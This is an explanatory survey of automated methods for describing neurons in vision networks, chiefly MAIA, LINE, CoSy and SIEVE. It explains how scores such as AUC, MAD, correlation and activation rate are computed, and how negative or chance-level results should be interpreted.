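- the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most
- Stable Diffusion, to generate images from text
- InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions
- a second copy of GPT-4V, which describes or summarises images without knowing what MAIA currently suspects
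- a log of earlier experiments.

MAIA often starts with the top-activating images and then tests its guess on new ones. In one case it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child. In another it used an image editor to add an antelope's horns to a horse. Such edits change one thing and leave most of the picture the same, so they give better evidence about what the neuron responds to than a collection of photographs does.

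The agent pushes towards high activations, though it doesn't maximise a score as the other programs do. Its log includes an instruction to keep experimenting if its images activate the neuron less than a threshold set by the real photographs. This can lead to what Rott Shaham and colleagues call confirmation bias. In one case they show, a generated underwater scene activated the neuron more than any photograph had, and MAIA gave an overly specific label without checking further. The image tools can also cause errors. Stable Diffusion tends to attach attributes to the wrong part of the picture, and InstructPix2Pix handles unusual requests poorly, such as replacing a person with a vase. MAIA can then reject a correct guess because the picture did not show what it had asked for.

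### MAIA and human experts on a transformer

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN and with eight interpretability researchers who knew Python, using 100 neurons from each of three networks. One network was DINO, the vision transformer in MILANNOTATIONS, and the other two were convolutional. The researchers received the same instructions as MAIA and wrote their own programs with the same tools. They labelled a quarter of the sampled neurons in each layer, about 25 in DINO, with one researcher per neuron. They typically needed seven rounds of interaction, and as many as 39 for the hardest neurons.

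The test measures how well each description predicts the neuron's response to new images. For each of a neuron's three descriptions, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral images, giving a pool of 42 prompts per neuron. For "intricate masks", it might write "A Venetian mask" as a positive prompt and "A red bus" as a neutral one. A second copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts from the pool that best fitted each description and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers generated the images and measured the neuron's activation. If a description is good, the neuron's average activation should be high on its positive images and low on its neutral ones.

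Each cell below gives the average activation on the positive images minus the average on the neutral images, calculated from the layer averages in the paper.

| DINO layer | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 1 | 5 | 1.10 − 0.94 = 0.16 | 1.19 − 0.74 = 0.45 | 0.63 − 0.34 = 0.29 |
| MLP 3 | 5 | 0.63 − 0.96 = −0.33 | 0.81 − 0.87 = −0.06 | 0.55 − 0.89 = −0.34 |
| MLP 5 | 20 | 0.85 − 1.01 = −0.16 | 1.33 − 0.97 = 0.36 | 0.84 − 0.84 = 0.00 |
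| MLP 7 | 20 | 1.42 − 0.77 = 0.65 | 1.67 − 0.82 = 0.85 | 2.58 − 0.54 = 2.04 |
| MLP 9 | 25 | 3.50 + 1.15 = 4.65 | 6.31 + 0.81 = 7.12 | 8.64 + 1.06 = 9.70 |
| MLP 11 | 25 | −1.56 + 1.94 = 0.38 | −1.41 + 1.84 = 0.43 | −0.61 + 2.49 = 1.88 |

MAIA did better than MILAN in every layer, although its advantage in layer 11 was only 0.05. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is often on a par with the experts, but on DINO this depends on the layer. MAIA had a larger difference than the experts in layers 1, 3 and 5, although none of the descriptions predicted activation well there. In layer 3, the neutral images activated the neurons more than the images meant to activate them, for all three sets of descriptions. In layers 7, 9 and 11 the experts were clearly ahead, and in layer 11 their difference was more than four times MAIA's. The experts used the same tools as MAIA but found something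 about these later neurons that it missed.

The experts labelled only about a quarter of the neurons, which is one or two each in layers 1 and 3 and about six each in layers 9 and 11. The expert results for layers 1 and 3 are therefore almost uninformative. The table counts all the neurons in each layer, including those the experts did not label, so part of the gap may come from comparing different neurons. Activation scales also differ between neurons, so one or two neurons with very high values could account for much of the layer 9 result. The paper also reports overall averages for DINO, but those for the experts and for MAIA's neutral images cannot be reproduced from the layer rows.

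Another weakness of the test, as Rott Shaham and colleagues point out, is that it mainly distinguishes between the describers. All 42 prompts come from the three descriptions. If none of the describers has identified the neuron's concept, the pool may contain no image of it, and every description will score low for the same reason.

The table also does not specify which quantity the researchers measured. A hidden unit's value after the GELU function cannot fall below about −0.17, yet the averages in layer 11 are as low as −2.49. The values must therefore come from before the GELU or from the block's output, unless the researchers rescaled them. Either way, the results do not apply directly to studies of hidden units after the GELU.

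Experimenting with generated images seems to have helped MAIA less on the transformer, DINO, than on one of the convolutional networks. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested two versions of MAIA on the expert-labelled neurons. One could use only real photographs, and the other could also generate images with DALL-E 3, a stronger generator than Stable Diffusion. Adding generated images raised the difference between positive and neutral images from 1.85 to 2.15 for DINO and from 0.44 to 2.44 for the convolutional version of CLIP.

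MAIA is also harder to run than the other describers because it needs a model that can handle code and many images at once. *Beyond Top Activations (2025)* reran it on ViT-B/16 with GPT-4o, a cheaper and better model than the original. About 20 neurons still got no description on the first attempt, and the researchers had to rerun them. They also tried other vision-language models, which often failed to write working code or lost track of the images in long prompts. OpenMAIA, a 2025 version, uses open-source models. *AnyBottle (2026)* adapts MAIA to smaller models that run locally. It shortens the instructions, asks for only one to three prompts or edits at a time, and tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds.

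### LINE: a loop guided by the neuron's activation

Zaigrajew and colleagues kept MAIA's idea of repeated testing but replaced the free choice of experiments with a fixed loop. Their method, LINE, uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. The language model works from a list of concepts and the activation each one produced. It never receives an image, not even the neuron's top-activating photographs.

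To fill the scoreboard, LINE runs 50 photographs of each ImageNet class through the network. It takes the five classes with the highest average activation and adds five random ones, which give the language model something to contrast them with. It generates images for these ten labels and scores them in the same way as all later candidates. Each round of the loop then has four steps:

1. The language model reads the scoreboard and a list of its own earlier proposals, which it may not repeat, and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
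2. The generator draws five images of the concept, with varied camera angles and lighting.
3. The network processes the images, and LINE records the neuron's activation on each.
4. The mean of the five activations becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.

After ten rounds, the language model receives the three highest-scoring concepts and tries to summarise them in a single concept. LINE scores this summary like any other candidate and returns whichever concept has the highest score.

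A complete published record of LINE's loop covers neuron 1255 in the last pooling layer of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the scene photographs of Places365. LINE follows the same steps on a transformer. On the starting scoreboard, "pool table" scored highest (0.88), followed by "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35). The other six labels, among them "beer glass" and "leaf beetle", scored 0.27 or less.

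| Step | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

LINE returned "weightlifting". The language model proposed this label at step 3, reasoning that pool tables, dumbbells and barbells all involve weights, which is not true of pool tables. The label still scored far above all others, including those proposed later. An advantage of LINE's design is that a poor argument does no harm if the neuron's activation confirms the guess. Three of the ten rounds were wasted on labels that were already on the starting scoreboard. LINE uses a fixed random seed for each concept, so these repeats produced the same images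 and scores.

"Weightlifting" doesn't explain why pool tables activated the neuron more than dumbbells did. The neuron may respond to two separate things, or to something that gyms and games rooms share, such as the look of an indoor hall with equipment in it. The loop never tested which explanation is right. Once "weightlifting" had the top score, every later proposal was about bars, weights or metal. The summary label, "table-based exercise", was meant to cover both concepts but scored lower than "pool table" alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE tends to follow the highest-scoring line of search and can neglect a polysemantic neuron's other concepts. The full scoreboard still lists "pool table", which a describer that returned only its final label would have omitted.

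Scoring by mean activation can also favour labels that are too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose it over the AUC because many candidates have an AUC close to 1, which leaves the language model with little to guide improvements. But the mean only measures how strongly images of the concept activate the neuron. It doesn't fall if the neuron is equally active on many other things, so the top-scoring label can have high precision and very low recall. The instructions to the language model encourage broader labels by asking for short concepts that generalise the best ones so far.

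LINE can propose any label, but on average the language model produced the winning label for only a quarter of neurons, and the rest kept one of the starting ImageNet class names. When the starting classes are unrelated to a neuron's concept, LINE may never find it. For example, it failed to find "graduation attire" for a feature in another convolutional network, and the researchers attribute this partly to the starting labels. Each score also depends on five generated pictures. For abstract proposals such as "weighted axis", changes in lighting and camera angle often affected the pictures more than the concept did, so a low score may mean only that the generator failed to depict the concept.

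## How a description is scored and what a negative or flat score means

LINE keeps the label whose images activate the neuron most. This is enough to rank candidate labels, but it doesn't show whether the top one describes the neuron well. A mean activation of 0.4 may be far above the neuron's usual level or slightly below it, and an output coordinate of a transformer has no natural zero to compare it with. To judge a label, a researcher also needs the neuron's activations on ordinary images. *CoSy* (Concept Synthesis) introduced an automatic procedure for comparing the two sets of activations in 2024, and Zaigrajew and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare LINE with older describers.

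### The CoSy procedure

The researcher starts with a neuron and a description, and then takes three steps:

1. Have an image generator draw a set of concept images from the description. The CoSy researchers usually drew 50 with Stable Diffusion XL, using the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]".
2. Run the concept images and a large set of control images through the network, and record one activation per image. The control images are ordinary photographs, normally the validation set that goes with the network's training data. If the neuron has a value at each position in the image, average them.
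3. Compare the two lists of activations using AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD).

With a for the activation on a control image, b for the activation on a concept image, and n and m for the number of images of each kind, the formulas are

AUC = number of pairs with a < b ÷ (n × m)

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) ÷ s

s = √(Σ(a − mean of a)² ÷ (n − 1))

INVERT maximises the same AUC, but calculates it from labelled photographs instead of generated images. Unlike the AUC, MAD has no upper or lower limit. A MAD of 2 means that the average concept image activates the neuron two standard deviations more than the average control image. The AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so one extreme image barely affects it, whereas MAD depends on the size of the differences.

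Other studies use the same names for slightly different quantities. Oikarinen and colleagues define MAD without dividing by s, so it stays in the neuron's own units and can't be used to compare neurons. The differences that Rott Shaham and colleagues calculated for MAIA were also in the neuron's own units. Oikarinen and colleagues call CoSy's AUC "inverse AUC" and give half credit for ties, while CoSy gives none. The rule for ties matters mainly for ReLU networks, because two images rarely produce exactly the same value in a transformer. A channel that is exactly zero on every image gets an AUC of 0 from CoSy's formula and 0.5 with half credit, and its MAD is undefined.

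Generated images are useful because nobody has a labelled photograph collection for a description such as "intricate masks". However, the prompts label only the generated images, so a control photograph that happens to show a mask still counts as an image without one. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that researchers therefore pair generated images with AUC and MAD, which such unlabelled examples barely affect. Suppose a neuron responds perfectly to golden retrievers, and 50 of the 50,000 control images show one. Even if all 50 activated the neuron more than every generated retriever did, the AUC would fall by only 0.001. There is a separate dispute about whether AUC and MAD are good measures of a description.

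### How the researchers checked CoSy

CoSy first tested how closely its generated images resemble real photographs. It generated images of 50 random ImageNet classes with two generators and five prompts, and used CLIP to compare them with real photographs of the same classes. The close-up prompt with Stable Diffusion XL gave the highest average similarity (0.72), and "a painting of [concept]" gave the lowest (0.64). For scene photographs, "photo of [concept]" worked best. The random seed made little difference. For six classes, each generated with ten seeds and scored on the matching output neuron of a ResNet-18, the average AUC was 0.998.

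They then tested whether networks respond to generated images as they do to real ones. They used 50 output neurons from each of four networks, including ViT-B/16. The correct label for an output neuron is the name of its class. The generated images activated these neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class did, but the difference was small compared with the variation between classes.

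The last check paired each output neuron with its true class name, then with a randomly chosen one. For ViT-B/16, the true names had an average AUC of 0.99 and MAD of 13.1. The random names had an average AUC of 0.49 and MAD of 0.09, both close to chance.

Scores for individual random names were often far from these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for AUC and 1.10 for MAD. Chance differences in which 50 images the generator drew would alone produce standard deviations of about 0.04 and 0.14. Most of the spread must therefore have another cause, probably that 50 images of one concept resemble one another. For example, a neuron unrelated to trombones may still respond slightly more or less to shiny objects on plain backgrounds. Wrong labels therefore often get AUCs of 0.7 or 0.3, at least on output neurons.

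### Scores for existing describers

*CoSy* applied the procedure to hidden neurons, whose correct labels nobody knows, using 50 random neurons from a late layer of each network and descriptions generated from 50,000 training images. Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with 100 neurons per network, and added Describe-and-Dissect and LINE. The table gives average AUC and then average MAD for networks trained on ImageNet and for two self-supervised transformers, DINO and its successor DINOv3.

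| Network | Year | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2024 | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 2024 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 | – | – |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 2024 | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 2026 | – | 0.87 / 3.56 | 0.88 / 2.81 | 0.85 / 3.40 | 0.97 / 5.28 |
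| ViT-B/16 | 2026 | – | 0.74 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 1.05 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.94 / 2.12 |
| DINOv3 | 2026 | – | 0.76 / 1.12 | 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.62 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 2.05 |

The main result in 2024 was that MILAN scored near chance on every network, while the other two describers scored higher. The researchers suggest that MILAN's low scores are partly due to labels such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns", which are hard to generate images of. They also found that scores fell towards the early layers of a ResNet-18, where neurons tend to respond to simpler patterns. INVERT has an advantage in this comparison because it chooses its labels by AUC, and LINE has a similar one because it chooses labels by how strongly Stable Diffusion XL's images activate the neuron. Describe-and-Dissect's low scores on the two transformers in 2026 reflect the bug in its code.

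CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did worse on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50 in both years. But CLIP-Dissect did as well on DINO as on ResNet-50, so the transformer design alone can't explain the drop.

MAD also separates the networks more than AUC does, because AUC cannot exceed 1. LINE's AUC fell only from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.94 on ViT-B/16, while its MAD fell from 5.28 to 2.12. If the activations on both sets of images follow bell curves of equal width, a MAD of 2.1 gives an AUC of about 0.93 and a MAD of 3 gives 0.98, so any further increase in MAD can barely raise the AUC. This saturation led Zaigrajew and colleagues to guide LINE by mean activation instead.

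An average score doesn't show how often individual descriptions score below zero. In 2024, the MADs of CLIP-Dissect's labels on ViT-B/16 had a mean of 1.29 and a standard deviation of 1.01. If the distribution was roughly bell-shaped, about one label in ten scored below zero. For MILAN, with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.76, the same assumption gives more than four in ten. Anyone who tests descriptions of transformer neurons will therefore get negative scores regularly.

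### Correlation and activation rate

AUC and MAD compare two groups of images. The correlation score instead uses every image in the probe set:

correlation = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) ÷ (σₐ × σ_c)

Here N is the number of images, aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and cᵢ measures how strongly the concept is present in that image. The two σ are the standard deviations of a and c. Each cᵢ can be a label of 0 or 1, the share of human raters who saw the concept, or a model's estimate. Zaigrajew and colleagues used SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well each image matched the label. The score runs from −1 to 1.

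When c is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to

correlation = (mean activation with the concept − mean without it) ÷ σₐ × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of images that show the concept. The last factor makes the score depend heavily on how common the concept is. Suppose that images with the concept activate a neuron two standard deviations more than the others. If half of all images show the concept, the correlation is about 0.71. If one image in a thousand shows it, like a single ImageNet class, the correlation is about 0.06. The AUC is 0.92 in both cases.

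This partly explains why LINE's labels on ViT-B/16 had an average AUC of 0.94 but an average correlation of only 0.026. With a MAD of 2.12, a concept found in one image in a thousand could not reach a correlation much above 0.07. The remaining gap could come from errors in SigLIP's estimates, from neurons that also respond to many other things, or from differences between generated and real images.

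Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, define a stricter score for generated images, the activation rate. It uses a threshold T that only 1 per cent of the probe images exceed:

activation rate = concept images with an activation above T ÷ all concept images

Chance level is therefore 0.01, not 0.5. In the bell-curve example with a MAD of 2, the AUC is 0.92, but only 37 per cent of the concept images pass the threshold. The activation rate also cannot fall below zero. If a researcher draws 20 images of a concept that the neuron ignores, most likely none will pass. The same happens with a concept that strongly lowers the neuron's activation, so the researcher cannot use the score to distinguish the two cases.

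### A worked example

Suppose a hidden unit has activations of −0.16, −0.15, −0.14, −0.13 and −0.12 on five control images. A real test would use thousands. The mean is −0.14 and the standard deviation s is 0.0158. The table shows the scores for three possible descriptions, each with three concept images. For each description, the correlation uses all eight images as the probe set.

| Description | Activations on concept images | Mean | MAD | AUC | Correlation |
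|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.13, −0.11, −0.06 | −0.10 | +2.5 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| B | −0.16, −0.15, −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.6 | 0.20 | −0.37 |
| C | −0.16, −0.16, +0.10 | −0.07 | +4.2 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

For description A, the concept mean is 0.04 above the control mean, and 0.04 ÷ 0.0158 gives a MAD of 2.5. The AUC compares each of the three concept images with each of the five controls, which makes 15 pairs. The concept image at −0.13 is above three controls and tied with a fourth, and the other two concept images are above all five. The concept image therefore scores higher in 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 of the 15 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.87. For description B, the concept mean is 0.01 below the control mean, and the concept image scores higher in only 3 of the 15 pairs.

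With so few images, small differences in the formulas change the scores noticeably. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation would give A and B MADs of +2.8 and −0.7. Giving half credit for ties would make their AUCs 0.90 and 0.30. Both differences practically disappear with a large control set.

Every activation in row A is negative, yet the description does well on all three scores. Adding 1 to every activation on both control and concept images would make them all positive without changing any score.

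Row C shows that MAD and AUC can lead to opposite conclusions. Two of its three images are at the very bottom of the control range, and the third is far above it. The third image raises the MAD to the highest in the table, but the description's AUC is below chance. When the two scores conflict, the researcher should look at the individual images. The description may cover two different things, only one of which activates the neuron, or the generator may have drawn something unintended in one picture.

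### Four results that people call negative or uninformative

A negative raw activation is a value below zero on a single image. In a hidden unit after the GELU, it means the unit's input was below zero and the unit is contributing very little. In an output coordinate, it has no fixed meaning. It doesn't count against a description in either case until the researcher knows the values on control images.

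A negative MAD, usually together with an AUC below 0.5, means that the concept images activate the neuron less than ordinary images do. This contradicts the description but can still be informative about the neuron, because activations with an AUC of 0.05 separate the two sets of images as well as activations with an AUC of 0.95.

A score at chance, with an AUC near 0.5 and a MAD near zero, means that the test found no overall shift in either direction. With fewer images, scores can fall further from these values by chance. With 50 concept images and a large control set, an AUC between about 0.42 and 0.58, or a MAD between about −0.28 and +0.28, is compatible with no shift. With five concept images, the ranges widen to about 0.25 to 0.75 and −0.9 to +0.9. The MAD of −0.6 in row B comes from only three images, so it is not evidence of a negative effect.

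A chance score doesn't always mean that the neuron doesn't respond to the concept. If the description is "bat" and the generator draws animals half the time and baseball bats the other half, one kind of image could raise the activation and the other could lower it. The average activation would be close to that of the controls, but the activations for the concept images would be much more spread out. Plotting the activations for the concept and control images, or comparing their standard deviations, reveals such a case.

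A correlation near zero means that the presence of the concept explains little of the neuron's variation over the whole probe set. This is expected for an unrelated concept, but it can also happen when the concept is rare, even if the neuron responds to it reliably, or when the concept is one of many things the neuron responds to. In the last two cases the AUC can be high. Researchers who report a near-zero correlation should therefore also report how many probe images showed the concept.

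### Low values after the GELU

The dip in the GELU curve below zero affects MAD, AUC and the correlation score because these also depend on how low activations compare with one another. It does not affect a describer that looks only at top activations.

Suppose that a hidden unit's input is around −0.5 on ordinary images and around −3 on images of snow. After the GELU, the activations are about −0.15 on ordinary images and about −0.004 on snow images. The snow images now have the higher values, so "snow" gets a positive MAD and an AUC close to 1, even though snow strongly lowers the unit's input. If snow instead raised the input from −3 to −0.5, the description would get a negative score.

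Apart from the +0.10 in row C, every activation in the worked example falls within this ambiguous range. An activation of −0.12 could come from an input of −0.32 or −1.35. The highest activation for a concept image in row A, −0.06, could come from an input of −0.13, which is nearly enough to turn the unit on, or −1.85, which is far from enough. The scores alone therefore can't show whether the concept in row A raises or lowers the input.

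Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the scores from the value just before the GELU. Clearly positive activations on the concept images also avoid it, because any positive output comes from a higher input than any negative one. The problem doesn't arise for output coordinates such as those Zaigrajew and colleagues labelled, because no GELU acts directly on them.

### Averaging over patches

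CoSy's second step averages a neuron's values across an image into one number. In a ViT-B/16, this can hide a neuron's response to small objects. Suppose a neuron detects birds, and an image shows a distant bird that covers 4 of the 196 patches. If the neuron's value is 3.0 at those 4 patches and −0.1 everywhere else, its average is (4 × 3.0 − 192 × 0.1) ÷ 196, or about −0.04. Without the bird, the average would be −0.1. An image with no bird and a value of 0 at every patch would rank above the one with the bird.

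How much this matters depends on how widely the averages vary between control images. If their standard deviation is 0.02, a shift of 0.06 gives a MAD of 3 and the test detects the bird easily. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the same shift gives a MAD of 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from chance. CoSy's close-up prompt helps because an object that fills the frame covers more patches, but the test then gives little evidence about small objects in ordinary scenes.

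Taking the maximum over patches would preserve the value of 3.0, but it makes the score sensitive to a single stray patch. The highest of 196 independent, normally distributed values is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above their mean, so control images would often have high values by chance. Some vision transformers also produce unusually large values at uninformative patches, which would make this worse. Reading the class token avoids pooling, but then a neuron's response at the bird's patches affects the score only if the information reaches the class token.

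Recent studies summarize a neuron's response to an image in different ways. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks images by the average over all patches and gives the top 20 to a vision-language model, which judges whether the neuron responds to one thing or several. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reads the class token of ViT-B/16 and of a smaller transformer. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses averages to choose each unit's top images but maxima for some other measures. A neuron that responds to small objects could therefore score at chance in one study and high in another. When a description scores at chance, it is worth repeating the test with the maximum, or looking at the map of patch values for a few concept images, before concluding anything about the neuron.

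### What a reliably negative MAD can mean

If the MAD stays negative for new concept images generated with new seeds and differently worded prompts, chance in the choice of images does not explain it. The effect may still have little to do with the described concept. Random class names assigned to ViT-B/16's output neurons gave MADs with a standard deviation of 1.10, so values around −1 were ordinary for unrelated labels. By this comparison, a MAD of −0.6 from 50 images is unremarkable, even though it is more than four standard errors below zero, while a MAD of −4 would stand out.

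To see whether a negative value is unusual for a neuron, the researcher can run photographs of all 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network and rank the classes by their average activation. If the concept's average is lower than that of nearly every class, the neuron probably has some specific relation to the concept. An average only slightly below the middle of the ranking suggests an ordinary wrong label. Since generated images can differ from photographs in other ways, it is best to compare the concept's generated images with generated images of the classes.

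Even a concept at the bottom of the ranking may have no direct effect on the neuron. For example, a neuron that responds to grass might be given the description "goldfish". Many control photographs contain some grass and the goldfish pictures contain none, so the MAD is negative even though fish have no effect on the neuron. Researchers can check for this by taking a photograph that activates the neuron, adding a goldfish without covering the grass, and measuring the activation again. If the activation stays the same, the absence of grass caused the negative score. If adding the concept lowers the activation in repeated tests, and adding other objects of the same size does not, the concept suppresses the neuron.

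For an output coordinate, goldfish may also be at the negative end of the axis, with something unrelated, or nothing nameable, at the positive end. The researcher can multiply all activations by −1 and repeat the analysis. This turns a MAD of −4 into +4 and, apart from ties, an AUC of 0.05 into 0.95. If the images with the lowest original values consistently show goldfish, and a describer run on the flipped coordinate also returns "goldfish", the label fits the axis but was assigned to the wrong end.

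These measurements cannot fully distinguish a concept that suppresses the coordinate from one that the coordinate represents at its negative end, because both predict low values when the concept is present. The two cases differ in what later layers do with the low value. A researcher could test this by replacing the coordinate's value on an unrelated image with its value on goldfish images, much as Huang and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-2 XL. If the network's prediction moves towards "goldfish", later layers use the negative value as evidence of goldfish.

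A hidden unit after the GELU has much less room to represent a concept with negative values. Its output can fall only to about −0.17, compared with activations of 2 or 3 on the positive side. A reliably negative MAD for such a unit more often means that the concept turns the unit off, or that the concept images lack whatever turns it on. The researcher should first check the unit's input to the GELU, because the reversal described above can produce a negative score for a concept that raises that input.

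### How describers read low values

Many description methods discard low activations before choosing a label, so these questions don't arise. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the judge receives only the top 20 images and their activation maps. Ji and colleagues also write labels from the top 20 images. They mention earlier methods that describe several ranges of a neuron's activation, but warn that low activations can lead to ambiguous interpretations.

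LINE does use low scores, since its language model receives the score of every concept tried so far. These scores are raw averages without a control group. They still rank the concepts correctly, because they all come from the same neuron, but they don't show whether −0.1 is unusually high or low for that neuron. If the neuron's usual value is −0.5, a score of −0.1 is promising, but the language model may treat the minus sign as a failure and abandon the concept.

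Chiaburu and colleagues told the language model that wrote their descriptions that an activation near 0.0 means the neuron "did not care". They studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, and tested raw transformer coordinates for comparison. They cut each image into 16 squares, had a captioning model describe each square, and converted the activations into whole numbers from 0 to 10. Negative values became 0 and the unit's highest value became 10. The language model then wrote a description from the captions and activations of five top images.

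The same or another language model then used the description to predict the activation of each square in ten further images, five with high activations and five random. The unit's score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. In this second prompt, 0 means that the concept is "entirely absent", which is not equivalent to the instruction in the first prompt. A neuron may not respond to a square that contains the concept, for instance because it responds only to large examples, and it may be strongly negative on a square that it responds to very differently from ordinary ones. The conversion makes all of these values 0. For a raw coordinate, this discards the negative values, which can carry as much information as positive ones, before the describer sees the data.

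The zeros also affect the average score. A correlation is undefined when all the values on one side are the same, so Chiaburu and colleagues left out units for which every actual and every predicted value was 0. Such units were usually rare among sparse-autoencoder features. Among the raw coordinates of a DINO transformer, there were 2 in the final layer, 127 in layer 8, 167 in layer 5 and 181 in layer 2, out of about 200 tested in each layer. Layer 2 had the highest average of the four layers, 0.30, but that average comes from only about 19 units.

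Rounding is a likelier explanation for the missing units than their having only negative values, because the selection required positive values on more than 320 squares across the dataset. If one extreme value sets the top of the scale, a moderate response of a few per cent of that value rounds to 0. The researchers take these cases as a sign that the language model does not predict activations where there are none, though they point out that a model which always answered 0 would pass the same test. In their survey of human participants, 6 of the 20 test images also had an actual value of 0 on every square. The language model correctly predicted this for 4 of the 6, but none of the 6 could count towards the correlation between its scores and people's. Under this scoring, a description gets no credit for correctly predicting that a neuron stays at zero throughout an image.

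## The view that the neuron encodes no nameable concept

When every label for a neuron scores badly, the neuron may encode no nameable concept. Most description methods can't report this because they always return their best candidate. Ji and colleagues object that this practice assumes every neuron has a well-defined function. If a neuron has none, they argue, a fluent description of it presents noise as a finding and misleads people about how the network makes decisions.

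Some neurons may not encode a nameable concept. A polysemantic neuron may respond to so many unrelated things that no short text covers them. Other neurons serve a function inside the network that has little to do with what the image shows. A describer will still find something to write about the images that activate such a neuron most, just as annotators in the BERT experiment sometimes found a pattern in random sentences.

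Ji and colleagues argue mainly from redundancy, citing two earlier studies for the claim that networks contain neurons that do not contribute to decisions. Redundancy counts against a description on the causal reading, but a redundant neuron can still encode a nameable concept. If two neurons both respond to dog fur, removing either one may not change the network's decision, even though "dog fur" describes both.

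### How SIEVE decides what to label

Ji and colleagues' method, SIEVE (short for Select–Hypothesize–Verify), can leave a neuron without a label. They applied it to the layer just before the classifier in two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and in ViT-B/16. It has four steps:

1. Record the neuron's activation on every probe image and divide the 99th percentile by the median. Keep the neuron only if this ratio is above 10.
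2. Take the 20 images with the highest activations, crop each to its most active region, and group similar crops. The program chooses the number of groups that makes them most compact and distinct.
3. For each group, use CLIP to pick the two best-matching concepts from a fixed list.
4. Have Stable Diffusion draw images of each concept, and measure the activation rate, the share of these images that push the neuron above the top 1 per cent of its probe activations. Discard every concept whose rate is below the average for all concepts.

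The first step is to find neurons that respond weakly to most images and strongly to a few. A neuron with a median activation of 0.1 and a 99th percentile of 2 passes, because the ratio of the second to the first is 20. If the median were 0.8, the ratio would be 2.5 and the neuron would fail, because even its top images would activate it only moderately more than usual.

The grouping step allows several labels for one neuron, so a neuron that responds to two or three things can still be nameable. The last step then removes candidates that fail its test. For one neuron in ResNet-18, SIEVE proposed "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for images of beards and 0.98 for images of curly coats. The failure of "small round beards" is not evidence that the neuron lacks a concept, since "curly dense coat" passed easily.

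The table shows the results for ResNet-50. The last column comes from a separate test on output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. It gives the similarity between each describer's labels and those names, as measured with a language model.

| Describer | Average activation rate | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% | 0.33 |
| MILAN | 46.1% | 0.31 |
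| Describe-and-Dissect | 51.5% | 0.44 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% | 0.45 |
| SIEVE | 86.3% | 0.45 |

CLIP-Dissect and SIEVE both used a list of 3,000 common words. For ViT-B/16, an online summary of Ji and colleagues' paper gives activation rates of 85.2 per cent for SIEVE and 57.7 per cent for CLIP-Dissect.

### How much of the gain is selection

Discarding below-average labels raises the average of a set without improving any label. For example, five labels with activation rates of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent have an average of 60 per cent. Without the two labels below 60 per cent, the average is 80 per cent.

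Ji and colleagues tested SIEVE on ResNet-50 with individual steps removed:

| Version of SIEVE | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| All steps | 86.3% |
| Without grouping | 81.5% |
| Without the filter on neurons | 77.9% |
| Without verification | 72.9% |
| Without any of the three | 45.6% |

Verification accounts for 13.4 points of SIEVE's 28.4-percentage-point lead over CLIP-Dissect. Without verification, SIEVE still leads by 15 points, but part of that lead may also come from selection, because the filter has already removed neurons that are hard to label.

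The paper does not state whether CLIP-Dissect's labels went through the same filtering and discarding. If they did not, CLIP-Dissect's 57.9 per cent is an average over good and bad labels, while SIEVE's 86.3 per cent covers only good ones. How much equal treatment would change the gap depends on how widely CLIP-Dissect's rates vary. For example, if they were spread evenly between 16 and 100 per cent, dropping those below the average would raise CLIP-Dissect to 79 per cent and leave a gap of about 7 points.

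On output neurons, whose correct names are known, SIEVE is no more accurate than CLIP-Dissect. It has a large advantage only on activation rate, the same measure it uses to discard labels. Verification does seem to remove some wrong labels, since without it the similarity of SIEVE's labels to the correct names falls from 0.45 to 0.42. SIEVE is therefore useful for deciding which labels to keep, but the claim that its concepts activate their neurons about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method overstates how much better it is at finding concepts.

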